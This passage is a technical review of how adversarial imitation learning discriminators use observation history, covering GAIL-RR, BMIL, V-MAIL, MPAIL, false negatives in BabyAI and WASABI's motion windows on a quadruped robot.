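### Why a separate memory might fail

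Gangwani and colleagues suggest that training GAIL-RR's discriminator to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the imitator's does not lead it to form an adequate belief state. They call this "a plausible explanation" but do not test it. One test would be to check whether a simple model could recover the velocities from the discriminator's memory.

The conjecture also doesn't fully explain why GAIL-RR scored only an eighth as much as GAIL-RF on Walker. GAIL-RR's recurrent discriminator still receives the current observation and action, which is all that GAIL-RF's discriminator receives, so if its memory were merely useless, the two methods should score about the same. The memory seems to make GAIL-RR worse.

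It could do so through overfitting, which Fu and colleagues also suspected in trajectory-level discriminators. With only 50 complete histories to learn from, a recurrent network may memorise the individual recordings and then give a low score to any new trajectory, however good. Scoring held-out demonstrations would reveal this. The Humanoid result fits this explanation poorly, because Humanoid's large observations offer the most to memorise, yet GAIL-RR beat GAIL-RF there.

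Alternatively, the discriminator may become too accurate. A longer input makes the expert and the imitator easier to tell apart, and a discriminator that is almost always right gives the imitator little guidance. Under GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, two actions with $D$ at 0.001 and 0.002 earn rewards that differ by only 0.001. Memory can make this worse. If the imitator stumbles at step 10, the discriminator's memory of it can lower the score of every later step, so the imitator gains little by recovering. A per-step discriminator scores the recovery separately from the stumble.

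Other explanations are harder to assess. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) warns that a recurrent discriminator trained only on complete episodes gives unreliable scores for unfinished ones, and GAIL-RR has to score every step, including those before an episode ends. Discriminators can be erratic in any case. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) stopped updating a walking humanoid's policy, kept training the discriminator, and found that the discriminator's scores for the policy's motions varied widely.

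In one variant of BMIL, the policy and discriminator share a memory trained only to predict the next observation. This variant scored well on Ant and Half-cheetah, the two robots on which GAIL-RR's returns were negative, but poorly on Walker and Hopper. History in the discriminator's input is therefore not harmful in itself. The harm more likely arises when the discriminator's classification loss shapes the memory, which would be consistent with both overfitting and easy wins.

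The results do not show that sharing causes the improvement, because BMIL also trains its memory on prediction tasks and no experiment gives GAIL-RR the same training. Sharing can even hurt performance. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained imitators without a discriminator and found that they did worse at the task when their memory also had to identify a hidden physical parameter. Using a separate memory for the parameter restored success to between 90% and 97%.

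### How BMIL trains the shared memory

BMIL's memory is a recurrent network called the belief module, $B_\phi$. At each step it combines its previous output with the new observation and the last action:

$$b_t = B_\phi(b_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}).$$

The output $b_t$ is a vector of learned numbers that stands in for the belief state, with no explicit probabilities in it. The policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid b)$ and the discriminator $D_\omega(b,a)$ are small feed-forward networks that take this vector as input. The objective is GAIL's, with the belief in place of the state:

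$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\max_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D_\omega(b,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D_\omega(b,a))].$$

Training minimizes the objective over the belief module's parameters $\phi$ as well as the policy's, so both are trained to make the imitator harder to distinguish from the expert.

In each round, the imitator acts for five steps and receives GAIL's usual reward at each one. A policy-gradient algorithm updates the policy, and the discriminator trains on the imitator's five steps and five consecutive steps from a demonstration. The belief module then gets a separate gradient update.

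Changing $\phi$ affects the objective in three ways, and the gradient has a term for each. The first two are changes to the beliefs that the module computes from the demonstrations and from the imitator's history. Backpropagation through the discriminator handles both. Changing $\phi$ also changes what the imitator does, because the policy acts on the belief. This third term needs a policy-gradient estimate, since the algorithm can't differentiate through the environment.

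### Collapse to a constant belief

An encoder trained to hide differences can succeed by giving the same output for every history. Gangwani and colleagues point out that a constant belief would be optimal if the discriminator received beliefs without actions.

Including the actions doesn't fully remove the problem. If the belief is constant and the policy draws its actions at random in the demonstrator's overall proportions, the pairs of belief and action have the same distribution for the policy and the demonstrator. The objective then reaches its minimum even though the robot falls over. BMIL's policy may only be able to approximate those proportions, because it draws each component of an action from an independent Gaussian, but the incentive to discard history remains. GAIL-RR doesn't have this incentive, because its discriminator trains its own memory to find differences between the policy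 and the demonstrator.

BMIL counters the shortcut with three prediction losses, in which each $g$ is a separate small network:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}^f &= \lVert o_{t+k}-g(b_t,\,a_{t:t+k-1})\rVert^2 &&\text{(forward)}\\
\mathcal{L}^i &= \lVert o_{t-k}-g(b_t,\,a_{t-k:t-1})\rVert^2 &&\text{(inverse)}\\
\mathcal{L}^a &= \lVert a_{t:t+k-1}-g(b_t,\,o_{t+k})\rVert^2 &&\text{(action)}
\end{aligned}$$

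The forward loss trains the model to predict the observation $k$ steps ahead from the belief and the actions in between. The inverse loss trains it to predict the observation $k$ steps back, and the action loss trains it to predict which actions lead from the present to a given later observation. A constant belief does not help with any of these predictions. BMIL uses $k=1$ and $k=5$, and applies the losses to demonstrations, fresh experience and a store of up to 1,000 earlier trajectories.

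Adding the losses raised returns on most tasks. On Ant, each loss helped on its own, and the three together did best. Gangwani and colleagues compared prediction distances on two tasks, and on both, adding five-step predictions beat using one-step predictions alone. They did not measure how much history the belief retained, so the gains are only indirect evidence that the losses prevent collapse.

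The losses also do little to preserve older memories. In the delayed-cue example, the demonstrator's last action depends on a signal from nine steps earlier. The action loss would in principle favor a belief that retained the cue, but BMIL trains on five-step fragments, so the gradient from the last action presumably never reaches the step where the cue appeared.

### When matching beliefs means matching states

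The case for comparing beliefs rests on a pair of inequalities. Writing $\rho(s)$, $\rho(b)$ and $\rho(b,a)$ for how often a party visits each state, belief or belief-action pair, Gangwani and colleagues derive

$$D_{JS}[\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_E(s)]\;\le\; D_{JS}[\rho_\pi(b)\,\|\,\rho_E(b)]\;\le\; D_{JS}[\rho_\pi(b,a)\,\|\,\rho_E(b,a)],$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the imitator drives the right-hand side to zero, it also visits the hidden states as often as the demonstrator does, although neither network ever observes them.

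The proof applies the data-processing inequality by treating a state as a random draw from $p(s\mid b)$, the state probabilities that a belief implies. This works only if the same belief implies the same state probabilities for the demonstrator and the imitator. Gangwani and colleagues justify this by saying that $p(s\mid b)$ depends only on the environment.

This is true of an exact belief state when both parties choose their actions from the same kind of history, but it may not be true of a learned belief. Suppose the demonstrator spins a wheel clockwise, the imitator spins it anticlockwise, and the encoder retains only the wheel's current angle. Both parties produce every angle equally often, so the belief divergence is zero, even though their states always differ in the direction of spin. A constant belief is the extreme case. The inequality can't rule out collapse because it assumes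 that collapse hasn't happened.

The assumption can also fail if the demonstrator has information that the history lacks. Gangwani and colleagues do not state whether their demonstrators received the velocities. If the demonstrators did, their recorded actions contain some information about velocity that the imitator's actions do not, so the same history can imply different states for the demonstrator and the imitator.

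Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only visit frequencies, so it doesn't help with the repeated left-or-right choice, where an exact belief state contains no information about the first action.

### Memory in a world model: V-MAIL

Later work moved the memory out of the adversarial game. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced V-MAIL, which imitates from camera images. V-MAIL keeps its memory in a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The model condenses the history into a compact vector, the latent state $z_t$, and is trained to reconstruct each image and predict the next latent state.

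The discriminator scores pairs $(z_t,a_t)$, but its loss never changes the world model, so adversarial training can't push the memory towards a constant or shape it to recognise individual recordings. The BMIL variant with a purely predictive memory also kept the discriminator's loss from changing the memory. V-MAIL's main addition is to train the imitator inside the world model, which supplies as many fresh trajectories as the discriminator needs without further steps in the real environment.

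With ten demonstrations per task, V-MAIL came close to the demonstrator on four of five visual tasks. On the fifth, rotating two balls in a simulated hand, it was the only method to make any progress. DAC, another adversarial method, often improved and then deteriorated, and giving its discriminator and policy separate image encoders did not fully prevent this. Rafailov and colleagues also tried using the world model only to supply latent states to DAC. Over three runs, training was steadier than from raw images but 30% less sample-efficient than V-MAIL. This suggests that a predictive memory stabilises training even when the policy does not train on imagined rollouts, but none of these comparisons includes a recurrent discriminator, and all of them measure return.

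V-MAIL's theory extends the inequality above and explicitly excludes demonstrators trained on the true states. Rafailov and colleagues call this assumption benign because an imitator can't be expected to compete with a policy that has more information. That is reasonable if the aim is a high score, but less reassuring if the aim is to check how closely an imitator resembles its demonstrator, since the demonstrator's extra information may be why the two differ.

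Training inside a model also lets the imitator exploit the model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues' bound on the loss of return includes the term $\alpha R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the model's largest one-step error, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 1% per step makes this term as large as the highest possible return, so the bound guarantees nothing.

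*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness. It builds on CMIL, a successor to V-MAIL that lowers the reward where several learned models disagree, and adds a second policy that gathers real experience in uncertain states from which the imitator can still recover. The discriminator still scores one latent state-action pair at a time, so it receives information about the past only through the world model's recurrent state.

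### Avoiding full histories: MPAIL

Some recent robotics work doesn't give the discriminator a full history. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) states that full observation history "would quickly become intractable", and *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) repeats the point. Neither paper tests the claim. It is plausible for raw histories, which grow with every step, but a recurrent summary like BMIL's has a fixed size and takes the same computation to update at step 1,000 as at step 1.

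In Han and colleagues' method, MPAIL, the robot's perception system condenses past observations into an estimate of the current state, and the discriminator compares two successive estimates. A planner then searches for actions that the discriminator rates highly.

MPAIL was tested on a small real car, using a single recorded trajectory that contained only positions and velocities relative to the car's body. One such state doesn't determine which way the car is travelling, but two in a row do. Over its best five laps, MPAIL strayed from the demonstrated path by 0.17 m on average, compared with 0.56 m for GAIL. It drove at 0.70 m/s, while the demonstrator drove at 1.0 m/s. Distance from the path measures resemblance to the demonstration more directly than return does. GAIL's discriminator received the same pairs of states, so the gap reflects the planner and the training it makes possible,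 and provides no evidence about longer inputs.

MPAIL's successor, MPAIL2, learns its own latent states from camera images. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) train the encoder only to predict future latent states. This allows another form of collapse, because prediction is perfect if every latent state is the same constant. They guard against it by blocking the gradient through the prediction's target, so the encoder can't make the task easier by simplifying the target. MPAIL2 learned a real pick-and-place task from human-operated demonstrations, reaching 82% success in under 40 minutes, but its learned reward still depends on only two successive latent states.

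No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow up directly on the comparison between GAIL-RR and GAIL-RF. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey, notes that most adversarial methods still use standard feed-forward or convolutional discriminators. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game with pegs and a ball, trained GAIL with a discriminator that receives a single frame and action. Training was stable, but the imitator played badly, and the discriminator had learned to reward staying close to the ball. The paper calls adding observation history "a natural next step".

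## One verdict per episode: instruction-following in BabyAI

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues had trained a discriminator on full observation histories several years earlier, in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*. It processes a complete episode and outputs one verdict at the end.

They worked in BabyAI, a two-dimensional grid world that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built to study how many examples a system needs before it can follow instructions. The agent sees only the 7 × 7 cells in front of it and receives an instruction in simplified English. The main experiments use three single-room tasks. The last column gives the number of demonstrations that behavioural cloning needed to succeed more than 99% of the time.

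| Task | Example instruction | Mean demonstration length | Demonstrations for cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | go to the yellow key | 5.0 steps | 125,000 |
| PickupLoc | pick up a box in front of you | 6.1 steps | 354,000 |
| PutNextLocal | put the green ball next to the red key | 12.4 steps | 250,000 |

(The last two counts may be in the wrong order. Żołna and colleagues call their figures very close to those of Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, who estimated 204,000 to 241,000 for PickupLoc and 245,000 to 323,000 for PutNextLocal.)

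A discriminator can judge GoToLocal without memory, because the final view shows whether the agent is standing at the yellow key. Żołna and colleagues argue that the other two tasks require memory. "In front of you" refers to the agent's starting position, so in a room with two boxes the final view can't show whether the agent took the right one. In PutNextLocal, the ball and the key end up side by side whichever one the agent moved, but only moving the ball counts as success.

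This shows that memory helps when the verdict comes at the end of the episode, but not that every discriminator needs it. When the instruction is to move the ball, an agent that moves the key instead must first pick it up, which the demonstrator has no reason to do. A per-step discriminator that receives the instruction could catch the mistake then. PickupLoc is closer to the delayed-cue example, because picking up the wrong box looks correct at the time and the evidence that it is wrong is in the opening view.

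### How the discriminator works

Let $c$ be the instruction and $\tau$ the episode. At each step, a convolutional network processes the current view, using an encoding of the instruction to adjust its features. An LSTM combines the result with the agent's action and its own 128-unit memory. After the last action, the discriminator outputs $D(c,\tau)$, its estimate of the probability that the episode came from the demonstrator. The objective is GAIL's, with the instruction and the episode in place of a single step.

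The imitator's policy has a similar but separate recurrent network. The policy's only reward is $-\log(1-D(c,\tau))$, which it receives when it ends the episode. GAIL-RR, which did badly on four of six simulated robots, also gave each network a separate memory, but its discriminator scored every step.

### Why the reward comes only at the end

There are two reasons to wait until an episode ends before scoring it. The first is that a discriminator trained only on complete episodes gives unreliable scores for unfinished ones. The second is survival bias, which *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed. GAIL's per-step reward is never negative, so an imitator can collect more reward by prolonging an episode than by finishing the task.

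In their example, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. The imitator goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator gives the backward step no reward, because the demonstrator never takes it, but it rewards the forward step both times. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour has a return of 2.44 and the direct route 1.78.

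Changing the reward to $\log D$ creates the opposite problem. That reward is never positive, so the imitator gains by ending the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this problem termination bias.

With a single reward at the end, extra steps earn nothing, and discounting slightly reduces the reward for finishing later. But per-step rewards can also be fixed. Kostrikov and colleagues add a marked state after the end of each episode and learn a reward for it, so that finishing can be worth as much as continuing. A single reward has the drawback that every action shares the credit, which is manageable over 5 to 12 steps but would be much more serious in the 1,000-step robot tasks.

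Żołna and colleagues also tried training the discriminator on unfinished episodes as well as complete ones, with the full set of demonstrations. Success rates fell on every task:

| Discriminator's training data | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete episodes only | 98.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Complete and unfinished episodes | 93.6% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

They suggest that the opening steps of a demonstration are hard to distinguish from a failed attempt. An ideal discriminator would give an uncertain verdict on the opening steps and a confident one on the complete episode. A real network has limited capacity, and if it trains on every beginning of a 12-step episode, 11 of its 12 examples are unfinished. The result supports training on complete episodes, but it is not a clean test of per-step rewards because the paper does not state whether the policy also received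 rewards before the end.

How an episode ends had an even larger effect. BabyAI normally stops an episode once the agent completes the task, but that would reveal the true reward to the imitator. Żołna and colleagues instead added a "done" action to the end of every demonstration and let the imitator use it to end its own episodes. With an eighth of the demonstrations, removing this way of stopping cut the success rate of their best method, described below, from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal, from 99.2% to 47.3% on PickupLoc and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal.

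They credit the "done" action with shortening episodes, which gives the imitator more attempts in the same number of steps. The action may also help because an imitator that can't stop keeps acting after it has completed the task, and a discriminator that reads the whole episode could then recognise it by the episode's length alone.

### False negatives

The paper mainly addresses a labelling problem. The discriminator learns to give low scores to all of the imitator's episodes, even those that did exactly what the instruction required. Żołna and colleagues call these successful episodes false negatives. There are almost none early in training, but they become common as the imitator improves. The discriminator can then reduce its loss only by finding quirks of the demonstrations that are unrelated to the task.

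In theory, this need not do harm. Suppose the demonstrator always succeeds, the imitator succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its episodes, and successful episodes look the same whoever produced them. The ideal discriminator outputs $1/(1+s)$ for a success and 0 for a failure. As $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the reward for success falls from 2.40 to 0.75, but the reward for failure stays at 0, so the imitator always has a reason to succeed.

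The harm comes from finite data, because the discriminator can memorise its training examples and then score a new success as low as a failure. The same kind of memorisation may have hurt GAIL-RR.

To measure the damage, Żołna and colleagues used the environment's true reward to remove the imitator's successes from the discriminator's training data. They call this oracle filtering. It is only a diagnostic, since anyone with access to the true reward could train on it directly.

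Their practical remedy, fake conditioning, pairs each of the imitator's episodes with a different instruction before labelling it negative. If the imitator is told to go to the yellow key and gets there, training might pair that episode with "go to the blue ball". The negative label is then almost certainly correct, because the episode is unlikely to satisfy the new instruction. The demonstrations keep their real instructions and remain the positive examples.

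The substitute instruction may name an object that isn't in the room, in which case the discriminator could identify the negative example from the opening view, without learning anything about the imitator's actions. A second discriminator, the done detector, reduces this risk by learning to tell complete demonstrations from truncated ones. The two discriminators are separate outputs of one network, and the imitator receives the average of their rewards.

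The success rates below are averages over three runs. The smallest datasets contain about 2,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal, 5,500 for PickupLoc and 3,900 for PutNextLocal.

| Task and share of demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Recurrent GAIL | With oracle filtering | With fake conditioning and done detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal, 1/64 | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| GoToLocal, 1/8 | 90.8% | 86.6% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
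| GoToLocal, all | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| PickupLoc, 1/64 | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| PickupLoc, 1/8 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| PickupLoc, all | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| PutNextLocal, 1/64 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |
| PutNextLocal, 1/8 | 77.9% | 80.8% | 93.1% | 99.6% |
| PutNextLocal, all | 99.9% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

Without a remedy, recurrent GAIL was usually worse than behavioural cloning, even though it could also practise in the environment. Oracle filtering helped in every row, most of all with few demonstrations, as expected if memorisation was the problem. Żołna and colleagues write that it solved every task with an eighth of the data, but on PutNextLocal it never reached their 99% threshold.

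Oracle filtering removes wrong labels, but it also gives the discriminator information that ordinary GAIL lacks about which episodes failed. Fake conditioning also trains the discriminator on the same kind of episode with right and wrong instructions. On PutNextLocal with 1/64 of the data, oracle filtering removed every false negative and reached 66.7%, while fake conditioning without the done detector reached 91.4%. At least some of that gain must therefore come from something other than removing false negatives, probably from learning what the instructions mean.

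A variant without adversarial training supports this explanation. It trains the discriminator only on demonstrations, paired with real and substitute instructions, and adds the done detector. With 1/64 of the data, it reached 99.4%, 93.1% and 96.9% on the three tasks. Without the done detector, it reached only 53.1% on PutNextLocal even with all the data, apparently because the imitator produced episodes that the discriminator wrongly scored as successes.

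### What the memory contributes

The gains from better labels are just as large on GoToLocal, which doesn't need memory because the final view is enough. On an even simpler task with only one instruction, "go to the red ball", oracle filtering raised success from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest dataset.

No experiment in the paper removes the discriminator's memory, so the memory's contribution is unknown. The 99% success on PickupLoc is indirect evidence that the discriminator uses memory of the starting layout, because a discriminator that scored only the final view would also reward the imitator for taking the wrong one of two boxes. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a room contains two objects that fit the description, which the paper doesn't report.

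The experiments also test only short memories. A recurrent network learns what to remember through backpropagation through time, which traces an error back through earlier steps. Żołna and colleagues limit this to 20 steps for both networks. An error at step 50 can therefore change how the network handles steps 31 to 50, but it can't train the network to store an observation from step 1. The network can still carry such information forward if it has learned to do so from shorter episodes.

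Most demonstrations in the three tasks are shorter than 20 steps, so the limit probably did little harm. It would matter in BabyAI's multi-room levels, where Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues report mean demonstration lengths of 31 to 110 steps. In one of those levels, instructions also refer to objects by their position relative to the agent's start. Its demonstrations average 48 steps, so the training signal usually wouldn't reach the opening view. A longer limit is possible but requires more computation and storage. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues used 80 steps for their larger behavioural-cloning model.

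### The same failure in other systems

False negatives also affect discriminators without memory. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, describe the problem for a discriminator that scores single states. They treat the imitator's data as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a fraction $\eta$ of it is successful and looks like the demonstrations, then

$$(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[-\log(1-D)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[-\log(1-D)].$$

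The left-hand side is the loss on failures, and the right-hand side uses only the imitator's data and the demonstrations, so the discriminator can learn from failures that nobody has identified. The weakness is that someone has to choose $\eta$, although the imitator's true success rate changes throughout training. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applies the method to a fixed dataset and sets $\eta$ to 0.5.

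*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) argues that the usual negative labels are justified because the imitator performs poorly for most of its training. This is reasonable for the early stages, but with the smallest dataset, recurrent GAIL got stuck at 52% success on GoToLocal. False negatives can apparently do harm even while about half of the imitator's episodes still fail.

The problem also arises in work that trains language models to reason from demonstrations. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that labelling all of the imitator's output negative teaches the discriminator to recognise style. They label an output positive if its final answer matches the demonstrator's. On school mathematics problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. They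 also corrupt demonstrations to create negative examples in the demonstrator's style, much as fake conditioning can pair a demonstration with the wrong instruction. A reward based only on the end of the text did best in seven of their nine main comparisons, which fits the BabyAI results.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) changed the discriminator's task instead of its labels. A discriminator that judges one answer at a time ends up guessing as the imitator approaches the demonstrator's level, which makes its rewards noisy. Their discriminator compares the imitator's and demonstrator's answers to the same question and can declare a tie. A small model's accuracy on harder mathematics problems was 41.3% with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% without the paired comparison. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the benefit of allowing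 ties is uncertain.

### Completing the task or matching the demonstrator

The term "false negative" assumes that the discriminator's job is to detect success. Xu and Denil make this assumption explicit when they write that the ultimate goal in most imitation problems is to complete the task "rather than just imitating the expert behaviors". If the goal is instead to match the demonstrator's trajectory distribution, the ordinary label is correct, because the episode came from the imitator.

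Filtering out successes can therefore remove the imitator's incentive to match the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator walks around an obstacle on the left in 70% of episodes and on the right in 30%, while the imitator always succeeds but always goes left. In ordinary GAIL, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.41 for the left route and 1 for the right, so the imitator gets more reward for going right. Oracle filtering removes successful episodes from the negative examples, so the ideal discriminator outputs 1 for both routes and the imitator gets no extra reward for going right.

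Fake conditioning has the same effect once the imitator succeeds reliably. The imitator's successful episodes then appear among the negatives only with wrong instructions, so nothing lowers the left route's score under the correct instruction.

Żołna and colleagues also tested blank conditioning, which restores some of the pressure to resemble the demonstrator. It adds another discriminator, which compares the imitator's episodes with the demonstrator's while ignoring the instruction. With 1/64 of the data, adding it to their best method lowered success on PutNextLocal from 98.2% to 81.5%. With an eighth of the data or more, it changed success by at most 0.3 points on any task. Pressure to resemble the demonstrator may therefore reduce success only slightly when there are enough demonstrations. The paper measures only success, so it doesn't show whether blank conditioning made the imitator's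 episodes more like the demonstrator's.

This trade-off matters more for human demonstrations than for those in BabyAI, which presumably came from its scripted bot. The "quirks" that filtering teaches a discriminator to ignore could include long-range human habits that the imitator is supposed to copy. Testing the discriminator on demonstrations kept out of training could distinguish such habits from quirks of the recordings. If it scores these demonstrations as low as the imitator's successes, it has memorised its training demonstrations; if it scores them much higher, it has found a real difference in behaviour.

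## Short windows of motion: a quadruped learning from rough demonstrations

A BabyAI episode lasts around ten steps, so a discriminator can process all of it. A robot that acts 50 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, and discriminators for robot movement usually receive a short window of consecutive observations instead. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica et al., 2022) introduced one such method, WASABI (Wasserstein Adversarial Behavior Imitation), and tested several window lengths.

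The robot, Solo 8, has four legs and eight motors. A person carried it by hand through four movements: a forward leap, a wave-like gait, standing up on the hind legs, and a backflip. A motion-capture system recorded 20 examples of each. Every observation consists of ten numbers that describe the robot's body: three for its velocity, three for its rotation, three for the direction of gravity, and one for its height. The recordings contain no joint angles or actions, so the imitator has to learn what the legs should do. The legs may also be unable to reproduce the movements the person made by hand.

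The survey *Learning from Observation* points out that imitation without recorded actions can work even when the demonstrator and the imitator have different dynamics. Li and colleagues relied on this to train a second four-legged robot, ANYmal, on the Solo 8 recordings, after adding 25 cm to the recorded heights.

### Ambiguous transitions and mode collapse

If the recordings of the backflip begin and end with the robot at rest, two consecutive observations at rest look the same before and after the flip. An imitator that never leaves the ground can then produce only transitions that occur in the demonstrations. This is mode collapse, where the imitator reproduces only part of the demonstrated behaviour. In theory, a per-step discriminator corrects it by lowering the score of transitions that the imitator overuses, but a difficult manoeuvre may earn little reward in practice until it almost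 succeeds, so the imitator may learn only the easy part.

WASABI's discriminator is a feed-forward network that takes the last $H$ observations as a single vector of $10H$ numbers. With $H=2$, it is an ordinary per-step discriminator.

A longer window helps the discriminator detect an imitator that repeats a fragment. Suppose the imitator loops ten steps of the demonstrated motion, so only the join between repetitions is missing from the demonstrations. The join appears in one window in ten with $H=2$, three in ten with $H=4$, and seven in ten with $H=8$.

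A longer window helps the discriminator much less against an imitator that stays at rest. If a 100-step demonstration includes a single 50-step pause, 49 of its 99 two-step windows show only rest, and so do 43 of its 93 eight-step windows. The imitator's windows show only rest at either length, and such windows are nearly as common in the demonstration at eight steps as at two.

### From least squares to the Wasserstein loss

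A longer window also makes it easier for the discriminator to saturate under GAIL's logarithmic loss. Adversarial motion priors, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for simulated characters, use a least-squares loss instead. For a window $x$, it is

$$\min_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_E}\big[(D(x)-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[(D(x)+1)^2\big],$$

and the imitator's reward is $\max[0,\;1-\tfrac14(D(x)-1)^2]$. If $p$ and $q$ are the frequencies with which the demonstrator and the imitator produce $x$, the best output is $(p-q)/(p+q)$. For windows that the demonstrator never produces, this equals −1 and the reward is 0. An imitator that gets halfway through a flip may then earn no more than one that makes no attempt.

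Li and colleagues expected this to happen with agile movements that the robot can't yet perform, so they changed the loss to

$$\min_D\; w_D\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_E}[D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[D(x)]\Big)+w_{GP}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_E}\big[\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2\big],$$

with $w_D=0.5$ and $w_{GP}=5$. The first part, the Wasserstein loss, has no target values. It widens the gap between the average scores of the demonstrator and the imitator. Without a limit on how steeply $D$ may change, the discriminator could widen the gap forever by multiplying its outputs. With such a limit, the largest possible gap is proportional to the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

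The earth mover's distance still changes when the two distributions don't overlap. Suppose the demonstrator's body is always at a height of 50 cm and the imitator's is always at 30 cm. If the imitator's rises to 48 cm, the earth mover's distance falls from 20 cm to 2 cm, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays at its maximum.

The last term of the objective is the regulariser, a gradient penalty that discourages steep changes in $D$ around the demonstrated windows. Li and colleagues also penalise large network weights. Neither penalty strictly limits the slope of $D$ everywhere, so the loss only approximates the earth mover's distance.

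The discriminator's outputs have no fixed scale, so WASABI rescales them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before using them as rewards. Some of these rewards are negative, so Li and colleagues subtract 500 for a crash to prevent termination bias. This penalty equals the discounted total of receiving −5 at every step forever.

### Two ways to measure imitation

For the hand-held recordings, Li and colleagues measured resemblance by dynamic time warping, which pairs the observations of two trajectories in order, stretching or skipping parts where necessary to minimise the distance between the pairs. They averaged this distance over all combinations of 20 imitator trajectories and 20 demonstrations. The table gives the averages in simulation (lower is better) and the window lengths each method used.

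| Skill | Wasserstein | Least squares | Standing still | $H$, Wasserstein | $H$, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 131.7 | 155.3 | 216.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Wave | 247.3 | 230.9 | 460.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stand up | 351.1 | 678.2 | 494.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Backflip | 477.4 | 813.8 | 877.7 | 16 | 2 |

The two losses worked about equally well on the leap and the wave. On the stand-up, the least-squares imitator was further from the demonstrations than a robot that stood still. Li and colleagues tuned the window length and learning rates separately for each method and task, so the comparison shows each method at its best but doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the window length.

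Dynamic time warping compares movements more directly than a task score does, but it is designed to discount differences in timing. Averaging over all pairs also hides a lack of variety. In the repeated left-or-right example, an imitator that always goes left has the same average distance as a perfect copy.

The other measure is a handcrafted reward, which, like task return, measures skill rather than resemblance to the demonstrations. For the stand-up, it adds up the body's pitch, its height and a bonus for keeping the front legs off the ground. For the backflip, it measures how far the robot rotates in the air. Li and colleagues trained expert policies on these rewards in simulation, recorded 1,000 trajectories from each expert and used them as demonstrations.

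With only body measurements, WASABI scored 1.54 on the stand-up and least squares scored 1.07, while the expert scored 2.24. Li and colleagues call WASABI's policies comparable to the experts, but that is generous for the backflip, where WASABI scored 0.36 and the expert scored 0.77.

### What changing the window did

Li and colleagues compared $H=2$, 4 and 8 on the stand-up, using the simulated expert's demonstrations and the handcrafted reward. Under both losses, longer windows tended to make training converge earlier and slightly raised the score. The backflip showed a similar but weaker pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that the imitator learns to avoid transitions that match only a short piece of the demonstration. This repeats the mode-collapse argument, but they didn't measure mode collapse separately.

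The benefit can't have been large. When they tuned WASABI for its main stand-up results with the same kind of demonstrations, the search selected $H=2$. For the least-squares loss it selected $H=8$, even though they argue that longer windows strengthen the discriminator and so don't suit that loss.

With the hand-held recordings, the advantage disappeared. Results measured by dynamic time warping showed no clear pattern across window lengths, and a longer window sometimes kept the robot from learning a movement it could learn with a shorter one. Li and colleagues suggest that human demonstrations already vary enough in timing to reduce mode collapse. That could explain why longer windows didn't help, but not why they sometimes hurt learning. A likelier reason for the failures is that a longer window contains more of the timing of the person's hands, which the robot's legs may be unable to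 match. If so, the discriminator can always distinguish the robot's motion from the demonstrations, however much the robot trains.

### How much history a window holds

WASABI's policy runs at 50 Hz, so consecutive observations are 0.02 seconds apart. The hand-held recordings have 100 observations for the stand-up and 60 for the backflip, or about 2 seconds and 1.2 seconds at the same rate.

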